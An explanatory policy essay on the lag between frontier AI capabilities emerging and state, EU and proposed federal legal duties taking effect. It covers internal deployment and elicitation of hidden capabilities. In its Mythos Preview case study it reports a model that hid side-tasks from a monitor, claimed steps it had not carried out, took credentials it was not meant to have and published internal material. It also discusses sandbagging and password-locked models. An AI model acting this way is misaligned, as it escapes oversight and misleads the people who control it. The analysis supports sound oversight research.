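# The delay between a new AI capability and the legal duties it should trigger

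## How a legal trigger works and how its delay is measured

A legal trigger is a fact that, once true, makes a legal duty apply. Lawmakers who regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have mostly chosen facts that become known only after a model exists, such as its release to customers, a test result, or an accident. The model has its abilities before any of these, so weeks or months can pass between when it could do something dangerous and when its developer has a duty to act. AI capability has recently grown fast enough for such delays to matter.

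A hypothetical case shows the sequence. On 1 March a company finishes training a model that could break into well-defended computer networks without human help, if someone gave it suitable tools and instructions. Nobody knows this yet because nobody has tried it. Testers discover the ability on 15 April, during the company's next round of safety tests. They spend two weeks checking the result, and on 29 April the company concludes that the model has passed a threshold in the company's safety policy. The company tells a state authority on 14 May. Officials read the report, ask questions and press for the safeguards that the policy promised. The company has them in place by 13 June, 104 days after it finished training the model.

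The ability emerged on 1 March. Emergence is the moment a model becomes able to do something if competently asked and equipped, whether or not anyone knows it. Activation is the moment the duty tied to that ability begins to bind the developer. It came on 29 April, because the policy made the safeguards depend on the company's own conclusion. The lag is the time from emergence to activation, which here is 59 days. If it is measured to 13 June, when something actually changed, the lag is 104 days.

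### The laws and their dates

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires leading developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models and serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

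New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, imposes nearly the same duties and sends the reports to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and later signed a bill that rewrote it to follow California's law more closely, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

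Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follows the same pattern and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. It was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start only on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and companies that sign a Code of Practice can meet those duties by following its measures. The Code was published on 10 July 2025 and the duties took effect three weeks later, on 2 August, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

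The three state laws share most of their definitions. Each covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Each addresses "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue condition adds a small delay, because a company whose annual revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

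### Four kinds of trigger

A release trigger fires when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Giving a third party access mainly to evaluate or develop the model does not count as deployment, so an outside tester may have a model for months before any report is due. Kwon and Casper trace the design to the regulation of ordinary products, where development ends before sale begins and the danger comes from what customers do. An AI company can use a model internally well before it sells access, and a trigger based only on release does not cover that period.

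A compute trigger depends on the amount of calculation used in training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Because intending to use that much computing power is enough, the trigger can apply before the model can do anything. The number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider every year whether the definition still covers frontier models.

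A test result activates a capability trigger. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds and contains no list of forbidden abilities. Each developer must publish its thresholds in its framework, assess its models against them, apply safeguards according to the results, and comply with the framework. Under the same arrangement in New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

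An incident trigger fires when something has gone wrong. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The term covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only incident that can be reportable before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

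Capability and incident triggers are after-the-fact triggers, which take effect only once someone has measured a capability or the capability has caused an event. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while late ones leave society exposed. It says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that could support firmer rules. Lawmakers can reasonably favor after-the-fact triggers because they apply the same reasoning to a single model. The developer is spared the cost of a safeguard until there is some sign that it is needed, but the legal duty then lags behind the capability.

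### If-then commitments

The capability trigger came into law from company policy. Its classic form is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary until they are. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability.

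In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to provide interactive advice that gives a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, or another weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

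Tripwire commitments are attractive partly for a political reason, which is that people who expect such abilities within a year can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive. The sceptics think it will require little of them beyond the testing. Companies can also plan around a tripwire, since a firm that expects to reach it in a given year can work out when its security must be ready.

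In Karnofsky's if-then formula, X is a fact about the model, and Y must be in place from emergence onwards. The weakness is that nobody can observe X directly, so a company has to rely on a test result, which arrives later. In the ideal test for the weapons tripwire, novices with the model and basic equipment would try to build the weapon, and testers would compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody could responsibly run that test. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless pathogen and tasks of similar difficulty, but such studies are expensive and slow. Most testers in 2024 used quicker tests that were easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not have reached it.

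Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. An example is having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way left to show this, and he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act. The better test takes longer, so a company that wants to be sure before it acts will act later. To remedy this, Karnofsky proposes a safety buffer, which sets the alarm below the level thought dangerous, at signs that the ability is near.

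Karnofsky also reserves tripwires for risks that are difficult to mitigate. He reasons that a developer may as well adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks plausible. The safeguards tied to a tripwire are therefore the slow ones, and some have not been invented yet. Unless the company has prepared them beforehand, the response could take longer than any other part of the lag.

### The stages of the lag

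For a capability trigger, the lag up to effective action is the sum of five stages:

L = waiting + elicitation + decision + reporting + response

Waiting is the time between an ability's emergence and the next test. If a developer tests every D days and an ability is equally likely to emerge at any time between tests, the average wait is D/2 and the longest is D. None of the three state laws sets D. SB 53's closest provision requires large developers to send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Kwon and Casper note that in the EU, a provider must reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, and that the provider judges what is material. If a company tests each model at the end of training, the wait is short for abilities that the training produced, but abilities that arise later,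 from a new tool or a better prompt, go untested until the next round of tests.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. If the first attempt falls short, testers may need days or weeks to find a method that works. They may also miss the ability altogether, which extends the delay by another full interval between tests.

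The decision stage runs from a worrying result to the company's conclusion that the model has crossed a threshold. The reporting stage then lasts until an authority knows. The state laws set deadlines only for reporting critical safety incidents, and these range from 72 hours to 15 days in ordinary cases. The response stage covers what officials do with the information and what the developer then changes. In New York and Illinois, the last legal step is a civil action by the attorney general for a penalty, which is likely to take much longer than the month in the invented case.

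With a release trigger, the delay lasts until the company decides to sell. With an incident trigger, it lasts until an accident or attack occurs, which is unpredictable, so the delay has no upper limit. With a compute trigger, the delay can even be negative, because the duty may take effect before the capability emerges.

### Growth during the lag

A lag in days means little without a rate of growth. Let T be the doubling time, the time in which a chosen measure of capability doubles. If the measure stands at the alarm level on the first day, then after t days it stands at 2^(t/T) times that level. Growth during the lag is therefore

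2^(L/T)

A lag of one doubling time doubles the measure and a lag of two quadruples it. Now let B be the safety buffer, expressed as the dangerous level divided by the alarm level. Action comes in time if growth during the lag has not used up the buffer, that is, if 2^(L/T) ≤ B. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the condition

L ≤ T × log2(B)

Under the formula, each doubling of the buffer adds only one doubling time to the permissible lag, so an alarm set at an eighth of the dangerous level allows a lag of at most three doubling times.

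The most widely used figures for T come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled every 89 days in the data since 2024 and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave roughly four months.

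In the invented case, the company tests every 90 days, so the wait for the next test is 45 days on average and 90 at most. Analysis, including elicitation and the decision, takes 14 days, reporting takes 15, and the response takes 30. The total delay is therefore 104 days on average and 149 at worst. The 15 days are California's limit for incident reports. The other figures are assumptions, and a real chain could easily be slower. The table gives the results for METR's 89 days, for four months, and for 207 days, which is close to the long-run pace since 2019.

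| Doubling time | Growth in 104 days (average) | Growth in 149 days (worst case) | Longest lag with a twofold buffer | Longest lag with a fourfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.25 times | 3.2 times | 89 days | 178 days |
| Four months (122 days) | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 122 days | 244 days |
| 207 days | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 207 days | 414 days |

With a fourfold buffer, the company responds in time at all of these rates, even in the worst case. A twofold buffer is less reliable. If the measure doubles every 89 days, the buffer lasts 89 days, and analysis, reporting and response take 59 of them. That leaves 30 days for a test to detect the ability, and with tests 90 days apart, the chance of one falling within that time is only one in three. If the measure doubles every four months, the chance rises to about 70%. To be certain of responding in time at the faster rate, the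 company would have to test every 30 days. Even with daily tests, the measure would grow by a factor of almost 1.6 during the 59 days of later stages.

These calculations assume that the first test after the ability emerges detects it. If each round instead has an even chance of missing the ability, independently of the others, the company will miss one round on average before it succeeds. The average wait rises from 45 days to 135, and the lag from 104 days to 194. At the 89-day rate, growth over that lag is about 4.5 times, which exceeds the fourfold buffer. The assumption that the first test succeeds is probably the most important one in the example, and a developer has no easy way to check it, because a test that misses an ability gives the same result as a test of a model that lacks it.

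The same arithmetic applies to the wait before a statute takes effect. The Illinois act's framework duty starts 544 days after the act's signing. If the measure kept doubling every 89 days, it would grow nearly seventyfold in that time; if it doubled every 207 days, it would grow about sixfold. The gap is smaller in practice, because California's SB 53 already requires large developers to have a framework and will cover many of the same companies.

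### Limits of the formula

Task length does not measure danger. METR's tasks come largely from software work, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Karnofsky's weapons tripwire has no natural unit, because it depends only on whether the novice has a substantial chance of success. To use the formula for such a risk, someone has to find a measure that rises with the risk and decide how far below the dangerous level to set the alarm. An error in that decision could easily matter more than a month gained or lost in reporting.

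Smooth doubling is also an average over many models. Capability rises in steps as each model is released, and some abilities may appear all at once when a model gains the last skill they require. In METR's January table, the horizon was 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of about 50% between two leading models. If one step is larger than the buffer, capability can go from below the alarm to above the danger level between one test and the next, and a formula based on averages will give no warning.

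During the lag, the best available model improves because the developer and its rivals train successors. The model that activated the trigger stays the same unless it gets better tools or further training. The clause about delay in an if-then commitment is therefore very important. If a company stops training and holds back its newest models while it builds the safeguards, its own capabilities stop growing, and its lag matters far less than the formula implies. Competitors' capabilities can still grow if they keep training.

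Adding up the stages can overstate the lag because they may overlap. A company can warn an authority while its testers are still at work, and it can build safeguards long before any alarm is raised. In New York, the deadline for reporting an incident may start to run once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if it has not formally concluded so. The total can also understate the lag, for instance when officials doubt a result and ask for the tests to be repeated.

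The value of T is uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level, and METR does not consider its June measurements robust either. With a twofold buffer, the 104-day chain is too slow if capability doubles every 89 days but fast enough if it doubles every four months, and METR can no longer determine from its tasks which rate holds for the newest models.

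## Internal use of a model before outside testing

Legal duties triggered by a model's release don't cover the period when only its developer is using it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts that period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. The period has probably become shorter since, but outsiders seldom learn its exact length. For GPT-5, the guide could establish only that METR had access for three weeks before the launch.

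The version of a model used inside the company is often more dangerous than the one released to customers. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because the developer has left out the training that teaches a model to refuse. Researchers need them, for instance, to find out what a model could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards. Customers reach a model through an interface that limits and records what they do, whereas employees may be able to rewrite its instructions, connect it to private code or let it start training runs. A safety test of the product therefore reveals only part of the risk inside the company. Some of these differences may be accidental. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentioned controls, still being built, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

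Companies also have reasons to keep a model to themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that a company able to automate its own AI researchers would pull further ahead of its rivals, and would gain by selling and disclosing less. Some systems might then never be released, so legal duties triggered by release would never apply to them. There is already some evidence of this incentive. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. Self-reported gains are weak evidence of real output, but they show how much the staff valued a model that the public could not use.

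### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff could previously use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour review. During the review, the company let only a small group test the model and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model runs commands and edits files on its own.

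The reviewers ran about a dozen quick assessments. They checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see how it would handle them. Security specialists pressed it to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, and it refused. The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals, but found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side-tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. After considering the findings, research leaders lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

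The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Over the following weeks, early versions obtained login credentials that Anthropic had meant to withhold, and one published internal material on a public website. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it began using the model. The automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions well, and rare behaviour appears only over many sessions. A longer review would have helped with some of this, but a small test group cannot reproduce the variety of work a whole company gives a model. Some of the evidence could therefore come only from wider use, which the review was meant to make safe.

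The date when outsiders got access is known less precisely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a first stage of use inside the company and a second in which a small set of customers joined a limited research programme. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic named the launch partners, extended access to more than 40 other organisations, and said that many partners had already been using the model for "several weeks", so they probably started in March. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which puts the number of initial partners at roughly 50.

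Delaney and colleagues report that the model was available internally for "at least six weeks", based on the 42 days from 24 February to 7 April. The public heard of it slightly before 7 April because of a leak. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about the model about two weeks before the column appeared.

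Anthropic also gave the model to several outside groups, including government bodies, to assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Unless otherwise noted, the evaluations in Anthropic's system card used the final version of the model, while employees had started with an early one, so most of the outside testing probably took place after internal use had begun.

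Capability grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks if it doubles every 89 days, and by about 1.3 if it doubles every four months. Both fit within a twofold safety buffer. The growth formula does not account for the larger problem, which is that the versions that behaved worst were working inside the company during those six weeks, with access that no customer had.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, contained two duties that might have applied sooner. When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, version 3.0 required it to publish a discussion of the model's risks. It also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when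 required by their RSP* argues that the first duty began when the launch partners got access, because their software runs much of the internet. Anthropic published the discussion only on 7 April.

The same author considers the 30-day duty harder to judge. If Anthropic had made its determination on 24 February, the discussion would have been due in late March, but the policy set no deadline for the determination. The complaint about public deployment is plausible but not conclusive, because a trial with a few chosen customers is not obviously public and the policy did not define the word. Anthropic also states that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale did not follow from the policy's requirements, so the most important restriction on the model was voluntary.

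### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Anthropic's internal use of the model on 24 February did not meet this definition, so it did not require a public transparency report. The launch partners are a harder case because giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation is exempt. If the partners mainly wanted to secure their own software, and the model's training exceeded the compute threshold, SB 53 required the report when they got access, some weeks before the announcement. The RAISE Act did not apply because it takes effect only in 2027.

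The California and New York laws both have separate rules for large developers' internal use of their models. A developer's safety framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its risk assessments and safeguards as part of any decision to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Both states also require quarterly summaries of internal risk, which are confidential. A company that reports a critical safety incident must state whether the incident involved internal use.

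The review could come early enough to matter, because it is tied to the decision to start using the model. Its weakness is that neither statute defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems or how far they rely on its output. By April, Mythos Preview would have met any of these tests. Anthropic described heavy use across research, model training and security, with the model often working as an autonomous agent. It is much less clear whether use was extensive on the first day the model was available. A cautious company would hold the review before anyone started using the model, but another might give it to a few hundred engineers, call this a trial and hold the review a month later.

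The statutes also do not specify how long the review must last or what it must include. A 24-hour check might well satisfy them, and the Mythos case shows how much such a check can miss. The duty would then take effect almost immediately but do little to make the model safer.

The summaries have a different weakness, because they are due on fixed dates. Suppose one is due every 90 days, on dates unrelated to the company's plans for its models. The chance that one falls due within a 42-day period of internal use is 42 in 90, or about 47%, so a state would be slightly more likely than not to receive no summary between the start of internal use and the announcement. In the worst case, a company files its summary the day before staff start using a new model, and officials don't receive another for three months.

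Officials have no independent way to check any assessment summary they receive, because the statutes do not require companies to provide the test results, methods or logs. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules and found the two laws the most explicit on internal use, but concluded that internal systems could still escape the intended oversight under all four. New York requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no such register, so officials must work out which companies the law covers. New York's register will identify the companies but need not list the unreleased models they are running. New York's act also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so a model trained and used entirely in California would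 fall outside it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers internal use. It distinguishes a model (the trained network) from an AI system (a model plus the software that makes it usable). Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". Since Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers who put systems into service in the Union, the Act appears to cover a developer that runs a system for its own European staff.

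The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, however, concern general-purpose models, and Article 2(1)(a) mentions those only where a provider places them on the market. On a narrow reading, a company that keeps a model to itself does not yet have these duties. Kwon and Casper, drawing on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, counter this reading with Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Employees usually connect the model they use to tools, code and company data, and this creates a system.

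The broad reading seems better for frontier models, but it has gaps. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law and create no duties of their own. Recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which favours the broad reading, since the most capable models would normally be in that class. The argument also assumes that the company puts the system into service in the Union, which may not hold for a model used only by engineers in San Francisco.

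A company might also claim that its internal use is research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or enters service. If internal use counts as entering service, this exclusion ends when that use begins. Article 2(6) excludes systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that scientists train to misbehave so that they can study misbehaviour. They think a model that speeds up commercial product development should not qualify. A developer could reply that designing better AI is scientific research whoever profits from it, but the word "solely" makes this hard to defend for a model that also writes the company's everyday software.

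The Code of Practice covers more of a model's internal use. Signatories have to assess systemic risk over a model's whole life, and the Code's definition of "use" includes their own use. Delaney and colleagues note that these risks include a model's ability to automate AI research, and that signatories must guard against a model copying itself out of the company. However, the most informative document, the Model Report, is due only when the developer places the model on the market. It contains detailed test results and an account of how the developer itself has used the model. For a purely internal model, the European AI Office would mainly receive the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

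The broad reading is hard to reconcile with this last point. If Recital 97 means that a provider places a model on the market by using it internally with tools, the Model Report should be due at that moment. If the report is not due then, the model must not yet be on the market, and it is harder to argue that the other model duties apply. Until the AI Office or a court settles the matter, a developer can choose the reading that lets it submit its detailed report later.

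### The proposed federal act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the US Department of Energy and oblige developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, whereas the state laws ask for summaries. Its main sanction is a ban on deployment by companies that do not take part. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover internal use.

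Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill provides no means of enforcement against a system that never leaves the company. A developer might use such a system for years without meeting its duty to participate. Officials could demand the weights, but only if they knew the model existed. An unreleased model has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to examine it, so unless an employee came forward, the department would probably learn of it only when the company decided to sell it. In practice, the strongest powers in any of these texts would therefore apply only from release.

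### Proposals for testing and reporting sooner

In *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment* (January 2025), METR argued against waiting until a model's release to test it. Even before release, thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue goals that its developer never intended. METR therefore wanted companies to test models before using them widely inside the company, and to tell outsiders more about what they had built.

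Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU to see whether their language could cover internal use. They found that, in most cases, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. A finding about what the words could mean under certain interpretations is weaker than a finding that the law covers internal use. The study also predates SB 53, in which California's legislature chose the narrow definition and dealt with internal use elsewhere, so the broad reading of "deploy" is no longer available for the state laws.

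Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, before using them internally. They also recommend that companies limit which employees can use the most advanced systems, set up a board to oversee decisions about internal use, and give selected officials a system card before that use begins. Under this plan, a government would have received the Mythos system card, or something like it, before 24 February, but the card would have lacked the evidence that later use produced.

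The IAPS standard is closer to current law and would let developers report after they start using a model internally. Delaney and colleagues first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or came from a new kind of training that makes its behaviour harder to predict. If so, the developer should check whether its existing safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, still holds. If it doesn't, or if there is no safety case, the developer would have to file a new report within 14 days. Quarterly reports would remain, to cover small changes that add up.

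If this rule had applied to Mythos Preview from the first day of internal use, Anthropic would have had to submit a report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. The report would have covered whether the model had the means to cause serious harm, whether it seemed inclined to, and what opportunities its access gave it. Under the standard, the developer has to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems, but does not have to show that the risk is zero. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and people could disagree about whether such an increase is meaningful.

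Researchers also disagree about which models such reports should cover. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper define it similarly. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that performs tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Under the first definition, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment when the first partner got access, even though Anthropic went on using it to build and secure other models. The second definition fits the danger better, though it would cover many more models.

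Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how long their models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much computing power goes to internal models. Developers would also report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Outsiders can sometimes test the safeguards directly. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

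### The cost to research and the point at which testing becomes use

All of these proposals would burden research, and some could create new risks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal work, its rivals may do the same. Details of safeguards could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model that came across them. They propose publishing only general summaries and giving the rest to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. This should prevent most leaks of commercial secrets, but repeated testing would still be expensive, and the hardest benchmarks need a lot of computation to run reliably.

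Researchers constantly change a model by retraining it on company data, giving it new tools or splitting it into variants for different jobs. Most variants never matter, and requiring outside tests of each one before anyone used it would stop a lot of harmless work, including safety research. If the duty applies only after a substantial change, the developer must decide what counts as substantial, and many small changes can together produce a very different model. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and retrains daily through February. By March it may have new abilities, although no single change was large enough to report.

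Internal use of a model may have no clear first day. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to find a fault in the software that trains its successor. This is both a test and a use of the model, because she learns how good it is and also gets her software repaired. If the model does well, her colleagues try it, and after a month the team relies on it without anyone having decided that it should. SB 53 requires a review as part of a decision, which may never be made in a case like this.

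Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a system does, whatever its developer calls it. Duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would depend on the company to report these facts. Alternatively, duties could begin once staff had used more than a set amount of computing power to run the model. This is easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

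Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview suggests a more practical point for the legal duty to begin. The company kept the model out of its agentic tools until research leaders lifted the block, so there was a definite moment when the model could begin to act on the company's systems without a person approving each step. A legislature could require a review before a company gives that permission, and let researchers question and measure a model in isolation for as long as they liked. The requirement would also have to cover partial permissions, or a company could connect a model to one tool at a time and never trigger the review.

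## Capabilities revealed only by better elicitation or scaffolding

A review before internal use can find only the abilities that testers manage to get out of a model, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network during a test clearly has that ability, but a failure may be due to poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Someone else may succeed with the same model a month later.

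*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. One successful prompt proves that a model possesses a capability, but proving that it lacks one would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those that nobody has thought of.

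### Ways to raise a score without a new model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training. They compared the techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well, once enhanced, as an unenhanced model trained with a larger amount, C′, the enhancement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by C′/C.

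In one example from the survey, researchers had a small version of GPT-3 attempt each math problem 100 times and used a second copy, trained to judge solutions, to pick the best attempt. The small model then outperformed one trained with about 26 times as much compute. Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold.

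| Enhancement | Equivalent increase in training compute | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a few solved examples | Over 26 times on one language benchmark, less on others | No training, but 5 to 50 times the running cost |
| Prompting to reason step by step | Over 9 times on many benchmarks | No training, but 10 times the running cost |
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 times on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% of training compute |
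| Scaffolding that lets a model plan, remember and retry | Over 10 times on a coding benchmark | No training, but about 80 times the running cost |
| Choosing the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 times on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% of training compute and 200 times the running cost |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 times on science benchmarks, over 67 times on mathematics | About 10% of training compute |

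Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many organisations can therefore afford to improve a frontier model, although few can train one.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen benchmarks that favored their methods. For step-by-step reasoning, a different family of models gave much lower estimates. The gains also overlap, so a tool worth a factor of 20 and a prompt worth a factor of nine probably do not combine to give a factor of 180. The general finding is more reliable, because cheap additions brought large gains in nearly every category. Developers have since built several of these techniques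 into their products, so a competent tester today would use them routinely. The risk now comes from techniques that testers have not yet tried, or have tried on too small a scale.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning could recover an ability that a model already had but did not show. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models to perform well without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples were poor, performance stayed well below the model's real level, no matter how many the researchers used.

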